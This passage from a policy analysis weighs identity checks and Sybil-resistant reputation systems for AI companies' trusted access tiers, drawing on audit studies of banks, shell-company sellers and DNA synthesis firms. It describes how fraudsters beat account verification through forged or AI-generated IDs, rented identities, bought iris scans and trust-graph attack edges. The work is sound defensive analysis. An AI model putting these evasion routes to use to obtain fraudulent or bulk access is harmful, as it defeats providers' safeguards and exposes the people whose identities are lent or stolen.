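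Anthropic's report includes one piece of evidence about accounts closer to the trusted tiers. Anthropic said that fraudsters most often exploited educational accounts, security research programmes and startup programmes, and that it had strengthened verification for all three. Each of these routes depends on a claim about who the applicant is. Anthropic did not say how many of the 24,000 accounts used each route, or whether any of them had looser safeguards, and it published the report eight months before introducing its present three tiers. Still, special status evidently did not keep fraudsters away, perhaps because of the rewards. According to Okta, Anthropic's startup credits range from $25,000 to $100,000, enough to pay for a much more elaborate deception than a new phone number.

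Sellers in other markets already charge extra for accounts with a higher standing. DomainTools' *Account Farmers and Sellers* describes a shop offering "high trust" agency accounts for Google Ads at prices from £5 to €300, and another selling TikTok accounts that had supposedly passed China's real-name check. These are only advertisements, and such offers can be fraudulent. Okta dealt with a vendor who offered a ready-made account at the AI video service for $40, but the offer turned out to be a ruse by someone with a history of defrauding customers. Even so, the €300 asking price is more than a thousand times the price of a US phone check, a difference that matters far more to someone buying 24,000 accounts than to someone buying one.

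## How well identity checks work

A trusted account is harder to fake than an ordinary one mainly because the applicant must pass a know-your-customer (KYC) check. The check combines several tests of different things, so an impostor who would fail one may pass the rest. The protection it gives depends on where the impostor got the identity and whether the company actually carries out every test.

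### What each step establishes

| Step | What the company does | What a pass establishes | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document | Examines a picture of a government ID for signs of forgery | The document is probably genuine | Whether the applicant is its owner |
| Live selfie | Takes a picture through the applicant's camera during the check | Somebody is present | Who that is |
| Match | Compares the selfie with the portrait on the ID | The person present is the document's owner | Whether that person will be the one using the account |
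| Screening | Searches for the person among existing users, banned users and official watchlists | The person is not already enrolled or barred | Whether they are acting for somebody who is |
| Purpose | Reviews what the applicant plans to do, with any supporting evidence | The account of the work is plausible | Whether it is true |

Anthropic uses the verification firm Persona to collect the document and the selfie. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, a user needs a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and a phone or computer with a camera, and the process typically takes under five minutes. Anthropic refuses scans, screenshots, photocopies and digital IDs, so users must show the physical document to the camera, which makes it harder to submit an edited image. Users "may be asked" for a live selfie too. Without one, a stolen passport could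 be enough, because nothing ties the document to the person holding it. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports that Anthropic may also ask for a facial geometry template, a set of measurements that software can compare with another picture of the same face.

Anthropic says it uses this data only to confirm who someone is. It has to judge the purpose of the work separately, using the description and credentials in an application for a trusted tier.

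Anthropic also applies the check selectively, for certain capabilities and as part of its safety reviews, so some users never face it. In *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, Qian (2026) mentions that she could still use Claude from mainland China, where Anthropic does not offer it, without triggering an identity check.

If the steps caught impostors independently, the chance of passing the whole check would be the product of the chances of passing each step. Suppose a forged passport survives inspection 30% of the time, and its user then gets past the selfie comparison half the time. The forger passes both steps 15% of the time. Better forgery detection would lower that figure, but it wouldn't stop an attacker who pays the real owner of a real passport to sit in front of the camera. The owner would pass each step nearly 100% of the time, so only the search for existing accounts and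 the review of the purpose could still stop this attacker.

### Limiting each person to one account

The search for existing accounts matters most against Sybil attacks. OpenAI lets one phone number verify three accounts, but it is stricter about identity documents. An individual can now verify only one account or organisation, and OpenAI may block access for anyone who attempts several (OpenAI, *API Organization Verification*). When OpenAI introduced the check in April 2025, each ID could verify one organisation every 90 days (Biometric Update, *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations*, 2025), so one passport could have verified about four organisations a year.

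Recognising a returning person is much harder than matching a selfie to a passport, because it requires comparing each newcomer with everyone already enrolled instead of making a single comparison. If software mistakes two strangers for the same person with probability *f*, and *N* people are enrolled, an honest newcomer sets off at least one false alarm with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*. With a million people enrolled, that is 63% if *f* is one in a million and 0.1% if *f* is one in a billion. A company can reduce false alarms by also comparing names and dates of birth, which OpenAI requires on every ID, but this would miss a returning person whose forged papers show a new name and date of birth. OpenAI's help page doesn't explain how the company recognises a returning person, and Anthropic's page mentions no equivalent limit.

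### Tests on sellers of shell companies

Financial firms have worked under KYC rules for decades, so they offer the best evidence on how well gatekeepers apply them. In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested firms that set up shell companies, which have no real business but can hold bank accounts and property. International rules require that the authorities be able to trace such a company to its real owner. In practice, they can do so only if the firm that sells the company asks the customer for proof of identity.

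The researchers invented 21 consultants and sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 firms in 182 countries, asking what it would cost to set up a company and which documents they would need. They assigned different versions of the email at random. In the baseline version, the customer came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Norway or New Zealand. In another, he came from a country known for corruption and worked in government procurement. In a third, he was a citizen of a country associated with terrorism and worked in Saudi Arabia for a Muslim charity. In a fourth, he offered to pay extra for confidentiality.

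Of the firms that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification and 22% asked for no identification.

| Customer | No reply | Refused | Wanted no ID | Wanted some ID | Wanted certified ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 44.9% | 11.1% | 8.7% | 16.5% | 18.9% |
| Corruption risk | 53.6% | 8.4% | 8.9% | 14.0% | 15.2% |
| Terrorism risk | 58.1% | 10.1% | 5.4% | 11.1% | 15.3% |
| Offered to pay extra | 49.9% | 12.3% | 6.0% | 17.6% | 14.2% |

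Under the rules, firms should examine risky customers more closely. Firms ignored those customers more often, but the firms that replied demanded certified ID at similar rates: 34% for the baseline customer, 33% for the one who looked corrupt and 37% for the one who looked like a terrorist financier. Silence usually wasn't a discreet refusal, since the vast majority of the silent firms also ignored a harmless question the researchers sent them later.

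A criminal needs only one careless seller. He would have found one after about 12 approaches in the international sample as a whole, and after about 18 with the terrorism profile. Far fewer companies offer frontier AI models, so nobody can try thousands of them. But if several companies give vetted users access to models of similar ability, the protection is only as good as the least careful company's check.

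Firms that sell shell companies in the United States did worst at checking identity. About 41.5% of those that replied wanted no ID, compared with 16.5% in the international sample, and only ten of 1,722 asked for notarised documents. Sellers in tax havens complied far more often. Findley and colleagues found near-perfect compliance in several countries that regulate these sellers, and Zimmerman's *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies* also links compliance to government regulation and audits. Telling firms about the international rules made little difference, but in the American sample, an email that mentioned enforcement by the tax authority cut offers of an anonymous company from 11.1% to 7.6%.

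The researchers repeated the test in 2020–21, after a decade in which many countries had tightened their rules. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports that offers without any ID rose from 8.7% to 10% of all approaches, while demands for certified ID fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. The researchers searched for firms more thoroughly the second time and the industry had changed in between, so the apparent decline in checking may not be real, but the figures show little sign of improvement.

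Their paper also warns that Britain's and the EU's public registers of company owners recorded what people declared without asking for proof. One entry in the British register was a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in Heaven. An AI company that looks up an applicant's business registration learns that somebody filed the form, but can rely on the details only as far as the registrar checked them.

An automated service such as Persona asks everyone it checks for a document, so AI companies are unlikely to repeat the worst failure in these studies. The results apply better to the steps that still need human judgement, especially the review of the applicant's purpose.

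### Tests on banks

Banks are a harder test, because they have compliance departments and pay large fines when those departments fail. For *Banking Bad?*, the same three researchers legally set up a dozen companies and asked some 5,000 banks for corporate accounts. They signalled corruption risk by registering companies in Papua New Guinea and Bangladesh, terrorism risk through Pakistan, and tax evasion through the British Virgin Islands and the Seychelles. Australia and New Zealand served as the baseline. Some emails also insisted on secrecy. The emails gave the company's five-year turnover as more than $500,000, $3 million or $30 million, again assigned at random.

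*Behavioral Institutionalism*, an early draft by Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2021), reports that banks answered 3,532 of 15,563 emails, or 22.7%. The 116 scholars of international political economy surveyed before the results came in expected banks to be far more sensitive to risk than they were. A link to terrorism or a demand for secrecy led to more refusals, but banks still willing to open an account applied much the same checks to these customers as to everyone else.

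Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) conclude in *Banking bad?* that banks "only marginally differentiated" between high and low risks, if at all. In *Replication Data for: Banking Bad?*, they put it more mildly, calling banks moderately responsive to risk, with small effects. The amount of business on offer made no difference, which counts against the idea that banks overlook risk when the customer is lucrative. The researchers suspect that the cause is standard procedures, which large organisations write so that staff don't have to improvise, but which leave little room for judging individual cases.

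The study measured replies to a first email, so it can't show how many of these companies would have passed later stages, such as a bank's review of their documents. But the finding about routine should worry an AI company, which also has to process many applications quickly and consistently. Anthropic has a two-day target for individual applicants, so its reviewers will need some kind of checklist.

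ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021) reports that about a third of the bank replies requesting identity documents did not specify that these had to belong to the company's real owner. An employee could have sent their own genuine passport. Findley and colleagues distinguish between establishing who somebody is and establishing how that person is related to the company. OpenAI's business check partly addresses the second, because OpenAI may ask for evidence that the person completing the check has authority to do so. That would expose a stranger using a firm's name, but not a real owner hiding behind an authorised representative.

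### DNA orders under a false name

Firms that make DNA to order face a problem much closer to that of AI companies, because the same product can serve a vaccine laboratory or someone planning an attack. In *Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences*, Esvelt (2024) told a US Senate committee that his team, with the FBI's approval, had placed sensitive orders with 38 of these firms under a pseudonym. The supposed buyer had no ties to the relevant research and claimed to work for an organisation that does no laboratory experiments. Thirty-six of the firms shipped the orders.

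The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, a trade group whose members commit to screening, called the study misleading, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). The consortium said that the firms knew the orders were connected with prominent laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and that its members had screened the customer correctly. Twelve of the 38 firms were consortium members. Only two firms did not ship, so at least ten members must have shipped.

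If the consortium is right, the test is weaker evidence of how firms treat a complete stranger. It would show that a respected institution's name can get an order filled even when the customer doesn't exist, which matters for any trusted tier that admits people because of their employer. Esvelt was sympathetic to the firms. They broke no law, they don't want to supply dangerous customers, and their trade group had asked Congress for regulation. He pointed out that nobody tells them which researchers and projects are legitimate. AI companies have the same problem when they review a stated purpose, because no register of legitimate purposes exists.

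*End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* describes further tests planned by EBRC, a research consortium for engineering biology. EBRC planned to approach firms in 2024 and 2025 as customers with different attributes and see how they followed up on suspicious orders. This design could separate the effect of an institution's name from that of the buyer's own credentials, which Esvelt's test could not.

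Rules for screening gene synthesis orders have developed slowly. The Biden administration tied federal research money to buying from firms that screen, but let the firms attest to their own compliance. *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), from ARI, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, argued that this permitted dangerous gaps and asked for audits and for red teams that pose as customers. ARI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) reported that the United States still had no universal screening requirement in February 2026 and that experts estimated 20% of orders go unscreened. Anthropic also accepts attestations about the security controls of organisations that apply to its programme. Red teams posing as customers would be an inexpensive way to check how well its reviewers, and OpenAI's, do their job.

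### Forged and AI-generated identities

Image generators have made forgery easier. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is No Longer Believing*, reviewed the evidence up to October 2026 and found that current models can produce legible text, edit one part of a picture without altering the rest, and keep a face consistent across several images. These abilities have ordinary uses in design, but they also weaken ID checks, because a matching portrait and selfie prove little if both may show the same invented face. Some models run on the user's own hardware, where no provider can filter their output.

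Human reviewers can't be relied on to catch fakes that automated checks miss. Wu and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Nightingale and Farid in which people did little better than chance at telling synthetic faces from real ones and rated the synthetic faces as more trustworthy.

How often forgeries get through is unknown. Chinese newspapers examined cases of AI-edited identity documents in April 2026, and verification firms publish statistics about fraud among their own customers. Wu and colleagues conclude that public reporting cannot measure how common misuse of current models is. The firms' statistics also count only the forgeries somebody noticed, so they cannot show how many were missed. Qian writes that AI-made IDs and deepfakes (synthetic video or audio of a person) have defeated checks on major platforms, but she gives no success rate.

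Identity checks would be a more durable defence if they didn't rely on how a document looks. Wu and colleagues recommend authenticated records from the source and confirmation through an independent channel. Most modern passports carry a chip with data that the issuing state has digitally signed, and an image generator can't produce that signature. Some mobile driving licences are digitally signed too. OpenAI and Anthropic both refuse mobile licences. This makes sense as long as they work from camera images, because a picture of a phone screen is easy to fake. If they verified the signature instead, a digital licence could be stronger evidence than a photograph of a plastic card.

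### Real people who lend their identity

Signatures don't stop someone from verifying an account with their own passport and then letting another person use it. This form of identity laundering, which relies on a willing participant, passes the document, selfie and match steps because the passport and the face are both genuine.

Qian describes such a trade behind the relays that sell Claude access in China. By her account, agents travel to lower-income countries in Africa and Latin America and recruit people to complete the verification themselves. Her account is plausible, but she notes that it rests on informal conversations and desk research, and she doesn't say how many people were recruited or what they earn.

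Worldcoin scans people's irises so that each person can enrol only once. Scans from people in Cambodia and Kenya were sold on a black market for under $30. An iris is about as hard to forge as any proof of identity, but buyers didn't need to forge one because they could buy scans of real people's irises.

The $30 price is for a different check in a different market, so it is only a rough guide. At that rate, the 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's distillation case would have cost up to $720,000, compared with roughly $6,200 for phone checks. Some laboratories might still pay that, but a reseller with small margins probably would not. Someone who needs only one account for an attack would pay just $30, so the price limits bulk account creation more than single attacks.

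Trusted tiers can also check professional credentials, a protection Worldcoin lacked. A person recruited off the street can prove who they are, but is unlikely to hold a penetration testing certificate or a credit for discovering a vulnerability. Renting an identity that qualifies for Anthropic's Red Team Access would mean corrupting an established firm, which costs far more than hiring an individual and involves people who might reveal the scheme. The lowest verified tiers are more exposed, since an individual needs little beyond a photo ID and a believable description of their work. Selling accounts after a hired person has passed the check is a separate trade.

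The people who lend their identities carry most of the risk, and they may have no idea what they have agreed to. Qian points out that a face collected for one check can later be used to open fraudulent bank accounts or make deepfakes, and that the legal consequences fall on the person whose face it is.

### Personhood credentials

An AI company doesn't need to know users' names just to limit how many accounts each person has. *Personhood Credentials* (Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues, 2024) proposes a credential that proves its holder is a real person without revealing which one. The proposal updates the once-in-a-lifetime identifier that Friedman and Resnick described in 2001.

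As with that identifier, an issuer such as a government enrols each person once, and each person has one lasting pseudonym at each service. The holder keeps the credential, for instance on a phone, which produces a cryptographic proof that it holds a valid one without revealing which. Two companies can't combine their records to follow someone, and the issuer can't see where people use their credentials.

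The limit is only as reliable as the issuer's search for duplicates, which has the same false-alarm problem as OpenAI's rule. The limit also rises with the number of issuers. If a service accepts credentials from five institutions and one person can enrol with each, that person can open five accounts.

Holders can still lend their credentials, because the proof establishes only that someone has access to a valid one. The rightful holder can hand it over or answer prompts on someone else's behalf. Anonymity may even make lending more attractive, since the lender's name never appears in the service's records. An issuer could require holders to show their face again from time to time, which would make lending more work, but a paid holder can do that too. The black market in Worldcoin scans shows that people will sell proof of being a unique human if offered enough money.

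These credentials suit the default tier best. They could stop one person from collecting free credit repeatedly or returning under a new identity after a ban, with little loss of privacy. They are less useful for a trusted tier, because a company deciding who may develop exploits wants to know the applicant's profession and employer, and the credentials conceal both.

### Who gets shut out, and what can leak

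Genuine users vastly outnumber impostors, so even when a check is accurate, most of the people it rejects are genuine. Suppose 100,000 genuine users and 100 impostors apply, and the check rejects 95% of the impostors and 2% of the genuine users. It would reject 95 impostors and 2,000 genuine users, so more than 95% of the people rejected would be genuine.

Companies can soften this by allowing retries. Anthropic gives users several attempts and then a contact form. If the trouble is a blurry photo, three attempts would let almost every honest user through. Three independent attempts would also raise an impostor's chance of passing from 5% to about 14%. OpenAI is firmer. It tells applicants that nobody can manually override a verification result, though some cases allow a retry or an appeal. It also says that anyone who fails keeps their existing access.

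Retrying doesn't help people who lack the right document. Both companies refuse temporary paper IDs, which may be all someone has while waiting for a replacement. OpenAI accepts documents only from countries and territories on its list. Wybitul sees a similar danger in requiring professional certificates, which may not exist in a researcher's country, and suggests working with regional authorities and offering manual approval in the meantime. Manual approval is fairer, but it brings back the discretion that banks and sellers of shell companies handled badly.

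The one-account rule also causes problems for people who administer several organisations. In *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, a 2025 post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer objected that the earlier 90-day limit, which was less strict than the current rule, ignored such people.

The same developer worried that biometric data could be sold if a verification partner went bankrupt or was hacked. SC Media reports that users had criticised Persona's data retention policies. Persona stores the images on its own systems, and Anthropic can view them there when it needs to, for example to review an appeal. This leaves one less copy for a thief to find at Anthropic. Anthropic's contract allows Persona to use the data only for verification and for improving its fraud prevention, and requires Persona to delete the data in line with limits that Anthropic sets. However, Persona also runs business checks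 for OpenAI, so a breach at Persona could affect customers of both companies. People can't change their face after a leak the way they can change a password, and stolen ID pictures could help an impostor pass another company's identity check.

Deleting data sooner limits the damage from a breach but weakens the one-account rule, because a company cannot recognise a returning person if it has kept nothing to compare them with. It could keep only a template of the face or a scrambled version of the document number. These would still be sensitive, but less useful to a thief than the original pictures.

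Identity checks also link people's requests to their names. Wybitul acknowledges the risk of surveillance and leaks, and proposes that companies monitor use with tools that protect privacy. The concern is greater for AI than for most services, because a security researcher's requests may describe a client's unpatched flaws, and other people's requests may discuss their health or politics.

### Deterrence and the trail

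Defenders of identity checks can accept most of these objections and still support the checks. Wybitul gives them two purposes, deterring misuse and leaving a trail, and a check can serve both without being unbeatable.

Identity checks deter misuse by making punishment more likely. Someone who would gain *v* from misuse and lose *L* if identified and punished should hold back when the probability *q* of being identified and punished exceeds *v*/*L*. If the gain is worth $5,000 and the punishment is equivalent to losing $200,000, that threshold is 2.5%. An account opened with a rented phone number may leave *q* close to zero, whereas one opened with the user's own passport could push it well above the threshold. A passport check should therefore discourage curious and opportunistic users, who might never look for a forged document. It does much less against an attacker in a country that won't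 prosecute, because *L* is small whatever the records contain.

In the shell-company study, one seller reassured a customer that "no information is taken, so none can be given". Police cannot obtain information that nobody collected. Advocates of DNA screening also argue for keeping records. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* argues that an order reveals both what someone wants and who wants it, so a firm can stop the shipment and report a suspicious buyer to law enforcement. *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping*, published by the biotechnology magazine GEN, asks for a legal duty to verify that customers are legitimate and to keep records.

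How much investigators can learn about an attacker depends on how the attacker passed the identity check. A stolen document leads them to a victim who knows nothing about the misuse. A lent identity leads them to the lender, who may be able to name a recruiter if police in another country are willing to ask. A forged document doesn't identify anyone by itself, although the selfie may show a real face and the payment may have come from a real bank. The investigation begins only after someone has noticed the misuse. For fraud or distillation, that may be soon enough to close the remaining accounts and recover some of the loss, but identifying the user can't undo the release of a pathogen.

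## Trust passed on by other users

A company can also rely on the judgement of people it already trusts, as Anthropic does when it lets an approved organisation's administrator add colleagues. Members of peer-to-peer networks rate one another, which AI users do not, and researchers have studied since the early 2000s how much an attacker gains by deceiving one trusted member. The gain depends on how trust passes between members, which works differently in a trusted tier than in a file-sharing network.

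### How EigenTrust works

On early file-sharing networks, malicious members answered almost any request with fake or damaged files. In *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (2003), Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina proposed countering this by giving each member a single trust score. The score is based on other members' experience of that member's files, and the opinions of trusted members count for more.

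Each member *i* first counts the good downloads it has had from member *j* and subtracts the bad ones, which gives *s*ᵢⱼ. It then sets negative totals to zero and divides by the sum of what remains:

*c*ᵢⱼ = max(*s*ᵢⱼ, 0) / Σₖ max(*s*ᵢₖ, 0)

This division gives every member exactly one unit of trust to hand out, so an attacker can't give an accomplice a million points. The drawback is that someone who has cheated *i* gets the same zero as a stranger.

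A member's overall score is the sum of the ratings they receive, each weighted by the score of the member who gave it. Because the raters' scores also depend on ratings, the network repeats the calculation until the scores settle, which took fewer than ten rounds in a simulated network of 1,000 members.

Attackers can exploit this basic version by rating only one another, because trust that reaches their group then never leaves it. Kamvar and colleagues therefore add a few pre-trusted users, such as the network's designers, and send a fixed share *a* of all trust back to them in every round:

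**t** = (1 − *a*) *C*ᵀ **t** + *a* **p**

Here **t** lists everyone's scores, *C* is the table of ratings *c*ᵢⱼ (transposed, so that it adds up the ratings each member receives), and **p** divides one unit of trust among the pre-trusted users. A member's score is the share of time a visitor would spend with them if the visitor usually followed a rating from one member to the next, but jumped back to a pre-trusted user with probability *a*.

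### What one attack edge is worth

In an example network with *a* = 0.2, A is the only pre-trusted user. A splits its trust equally between B and M, and both give all of theirs back to A. M, an attacker, then stops rating A and trades ratings with its own fake accounts instead.

| | M rates A | M trades ratings with its fakes |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.556 | 0.294 |
| B | 0.222 | 0.118 |
| M | 0.222 | 0.327 |
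| All of M's fakes together | none | 0.261 |

M's own score rises by almost half, and M and its fakes together hold 0.588 of all trust. Trust enters this group only through A's rating of M, which adds 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.294 = 0.118 per round. The group also keeps 80% of the trust it already had, so its total is *S* = 0.118 + 0.8*S*, which gives 0.588. The number of fakes doesn't appear in the equation, so M gains no more from many fakes than from one.

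The group's trust depends on the attack edge from A to M. The group would hold 0.189 if A gave M only a tenth of its trust, and nothing if A gave M none.

But the limit applies to the group's total trust, and an access scheme usually admits everyone above some threshold. If the threshold were 0.01, M could have its fakes rate one another evenly and lift 47 of them above it. A larger *a* would reduce the problem. With *a* = 0.5, the group's total falls to 0.286, but A alone holds 0.571, and the opinions of ordinary members hardly matter.

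### Colluders and spies

Kamvar and colleagues tested the algorithm in a simulated network with about 60 honest members, three of them pre-trusted. In the test against collusion, the attackers always sent fake files and passed all their trust around a ring of accomplices. When attackers made up 40% of the members, about 87% of downloads were fake without EigenTrust and about 10% with it. Honest members' mistakes alone would have made 5% of downloads fake. Without the pre-trusted members, the ring would have raised the attackers' scores considerably.

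Attackers did better when some of them behaved well. In one test, a group of spies sent only genuine files and gave all the trust they earned to accomplices who sent only fakes. The whole group had to supply about 400 genuine files to get 5,000 fake ones accepted, compared with more than 1,000 when each attacker sent a mix of genuine and fake files. The spies could keep this up indefinitely because they never sent a fake file themselves.

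Two other weaknesses matter more for AI access. EigenTrust reserves a tenth of downloads for members with no score so that newcomers can earn one, but an attacker with thousands of new identities could supply most of those downloads. Kamvar and colleagues suggest making identities costly, a defence that again depends on the prices of phone checks and documents. They also acknowledge that EigenTrust does not deal with a member who sends a virus once in every hundred files. The algorithm makes bad files rare, which is little help if a single one does serious damage.

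### Why someone has to be trusted first

The system has to choose some users to trust. Cheng and Friedman proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (2005) that no symmetric reputation function is sybilproof, although some asymmetric ones are. A function is sybilproof if no member can do better by adding fake accounts. By Traupman's definition, it is symmetric if relabelling the members leaves the scores unchanged, so scores depend only on the pattern of ratings and not on who the members are.

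In the proof, an attacker copies the entire network without deceiving anyone, by creating one fake account for every member and reproducing every rating among the fakes. A symmetric function scores accounts only by the pattern of ratings, so it gives each fake the same score as the member it copies. An attacker who used to rank near the bottom then owns an account that ties for first place.

Naming A as the pre-trusted user breaks the tie, because A's copy isn't pre-trusted. But it doesn't guarantee sybilproofness, as M's rise from 0.222 to 0.327 shows. A stricter method gives each rating a limited capacity and scores each member by the most trust that could flow to them from A. All trust that reaches M has to come through the attack edge, and fake accounts behind M can't increase that edge's capacity, however they are arranged.

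Even this stricter method would be a poor basis for handing out accounts. The trust that can flow to M can also flow on to any of its fakes, so each fake can have the same score as M. Yu, Gibbons and colleagues point this out in *SybilLimit*, adding that such defences stop artificial rises in a rating but can't limit how many fakes the system accepts. An AI company using this method would stop M from inflating its score but could still admit a thousand of its fakes. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues set stronger requirements than Cheng and Friedman's in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (2021).

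### Counting attack edges

A separate family of defences limits the number of fakes directly, using friendships instead of ratings. *SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2006) counts a link only if two people know each other well, as colleagues or relatives do, and trust each other not to launch a Sybil attack. Attack edges, the links between fakes and real users, are much harder to get than links among fakes. A large group of fakes is therefore connected to the rest of the network by only a few links, which is unusual among real communities.

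SybilGuard uses this pattern by tracing long routes through the network. Each member fixes in advance which outgoing link follows each incoming one, so two routes that arrive by the same link follow the same path from then on. A member accepts a stranger if their routes cross. In a simulated network of a million people, routes of about 2,000 steps were long enough for honest members to accept most other honest members. Routes from fakes have to pass through an attack edge, where they merge, and the merged route can hold only one account per step. Each attack edge therefore lets in at most about 2,000 fakes, however many the attacker has created.

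SybilLimit reduced the number of fake accounts that each attack edge (a real relationship between the attacker and an honest member) lets in to about ten. In a network of a million honest members, an attacker would need nearly 100,000 such relationships for the fakes to outnumber the honest members, compared with about 500 under SybilGuard. Yu and colleagues also proved that no method of this kind can do much better, because every attack edge must let in at least a small number of fakes.

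Both methods were designed for networks without a central operator. Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues built SybilRank, described in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*, for a company that can see every link. Staff first check a few accounts by hand, and these accounts start with all the trust. In each round, every account splits its trust equally among its friends. If this went on forever, an account's trust would depend only on its number of friends, whether or not it was real. SybilRank therefore stops early, when trust has spread through the real network but little has crossed the attack edges. It then divides each account's trust by its number of friends and ranks the accounts by the result, so that staff can inspect the lowest.

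Unlike EigenTrust, SybilRank never sends trust back to the starting accounts, because doing so would favour anyone who had got close to one of them. If attackers make their links at random, the number of fake accounts that outrank real users is at most proportional to the number of attack edges times the logarithm of the network's size. All three guarantees assume that attack edges are hard to get.

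### Two social networks, two results

Cao and colleagues tested SybilRank on Tuenti, then Spain's largest social network, with about 11 million users. They inspected the 2,000 lowest-ranked accounts, and all were fake. Samples from further up the ranking showed that about 90% of the lowest 200,000 were fake. Of the accounts that Tuenti inspected after user complaints, only about 5% were fake. Cao and colleagues estimated that SybilRank would let staff find about 180,000 fakes in 570 hours instead of 10,300.

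Above that point, the share of fakes dropped abruptly to about 50% and then to about 10%, because fakes with many real friends ranked among the real users. Tuenti's confidentiality rules prevented the researchers from publishing how many fakes SybilRank had missed, which is the more important number for a company deciding whom to admit. The researchers also left very new accounts out of the ranking, since new users have few friends and look much like fakes.

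The evidence from Renren, then China's largest social network with 120 million users, is much less favourable. *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (Yang, Wilson and colleagues, 2011) studied 667,723 fake accounts that Renren had banned. Most had no links to other fakes (the paper gives the share as over 70% in one place and about 80% in another). The largest connected group contained 63,541 fakes, which had 134,941 links among themselves and 9.8 million to real users. Even that group had formed largely by accident, when software that sent friend requests to popular accounts happened to pick other fakes.

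That is 155 attack edges per fake. Real users accepted only 26% of the fakes' requests, compared with 79% of normal users' requests, but a fake that sends 600 automated requests still gets about 155 friends. One program for running such accounts cost $37. At SybilLimit's rate of ten fakes per attack edge, this group alone had enough edges to let in 98 million fakes, so the guarantee was worthless on Renren.

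Cao and colleagues attribute the difference to Tuenti's admission rule. People could join only by invitation, so every fake account had at least one link, to whoever had invited it, and fakes at Tuenti did form dense groups. The difference may also come partly from how the two teams chose their fakes, since SybilRank finds fakes that cluster.

A later trial suggests that SybilRank's success at Tuenti was fragile. A successor, Íntegro, first predicts which real users are likely to befriend fakes, then gives their links less weight. Boshmaf (2016) reports that Íntegro was up to ten times as precise as SybilRank at Tuenti. Precision can't exceed 100%, so SybilRank's must have been around 10% or lower where the gap was widest, compared with 90% in the first trial.

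Yang and colleagues detected fake accounts on Renren by their behaviour. Their simple detector used how often an account sent friend requests, how many of them people accepted, and whether its friends knew one another. It identified about 99% of fakes in a test on 2,000 accounts and wrongly flagged 0.5% of real users. Renren used it to ban about 100,000 accounts in six months.

### Limiting the gain instead of finding the fakes

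If fake accounts can look like real ones, a system can try to make them not worth creating, without identifying them. *MeritRank* (Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse, 2022) takes this approach. It conjectures that a reputation system can't be general-purpose, independent of trusted parties and fully resistant to Sybil attacks at once. An AI company loses nothing by giving up independence from trusted parties, because it is a trusted party itself.

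MeritRank requires that the reputation an attacker gains from any number of fake accounts stay within a fixed multiple of what the attacker has earned through real work. It reduces trust with each step away from the person making the judgement, and it discounts members who can be reached only through a single connection. In tests on more than 150 weeks of records from MakerDAO, an online financial community, both measures limited the attacker's gain. Letting old ratings expire made the system easier to exploit.

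In *Sustainable Cooperation in Peer-To-Peer Networks* (2023), Nasrulin, Chotkan and Pouwelse describe a system using MeritRank that they deployed to 27,259 internet users. They acknowledge that MeritRank can overlook the work of honest members who have no connection to whoever is judging them. Independent security researchers face the same problem when a company trusts people mainly through their employers.

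In the most recent work, from November 2026, Prost proposed scoring each account by the weakest of several signals instead of their average, so that an attacker who buys praise from fake accounts gains nothing unless every other signal rises too. In his simulations, networks of fake accounts lost rank once they grew beyond a small size, but honest accounts' ranks matched the quality of their work less closely. He used only synthetic data and hasn't built the system.

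Another approach holds members responsible for the people they invite. Werthenbach and Pouwelse (2022), in *Survey on social reputation mechanisms*, describe an invitation-only scheme called Trust by Association, in which a member's score combines their own record with the average record of their invitees. Suppose the invitees' average makes up 30% of the score and everyone starts at 0.9. If a member's only invitee is a fraud whose record falls to zero, the member's score drops to 0.63. If the member has ten invitees and one is a fraud, it drops only to 0.87. Because the scheme uses an average, each fraud lowers a member's score less when the member has invited more people.

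### Seats, platforms and clients

In Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, Anthropic corresponds to A, the only user trusted from the start. Trust passes from Anthropic to organisations and then to people it may never have examined. Under its October 2026 rules, this can happen in four ways.

| Route | Who decides on each new person | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| An approved organisation gives an employee a seat | The organisation | A cap on users in the upper two tiers |
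| A coding tool or other platform enrols a customer | Anthropic | The customer must apply to Anthropic; Specialized Access is unavailable |
| A security firm uses the model to serve clients | The firm, once Anthropic has approved the service | Only the firm's staff may use the model |
| A company sells a product built on the model | Nobody so far | Anthropic was not yet reviewing applications |

The platform route passes on very little trust. A platform can give its customer a short-lived enrolment link, but the customer then signs in with an Anthropic account and goes through the ordinary application. A careless platform can therefore send Anthropic bad applicants but can't admit them.

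Client work gets closer scrutiny than internal work. A firm must apply separately for each service, accept six security commitments and name a company officer who signs off on them. Its clients may not prompt the model or see its raw output. They receive only finished work, such as a report of findings or repaired code. If the firm follows these rules, it can't pass its model access on to clients.

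The finished work can still be dangerous, since a list of the flaws in a hospital's network would also help an attacker. The rules require the client to own or operate the systems being examined, but it is the firm that deals with the client and can check this. A client who lies to the firm about owning a system and is believed can get the most useful part of what trusted access provides without holding an account.

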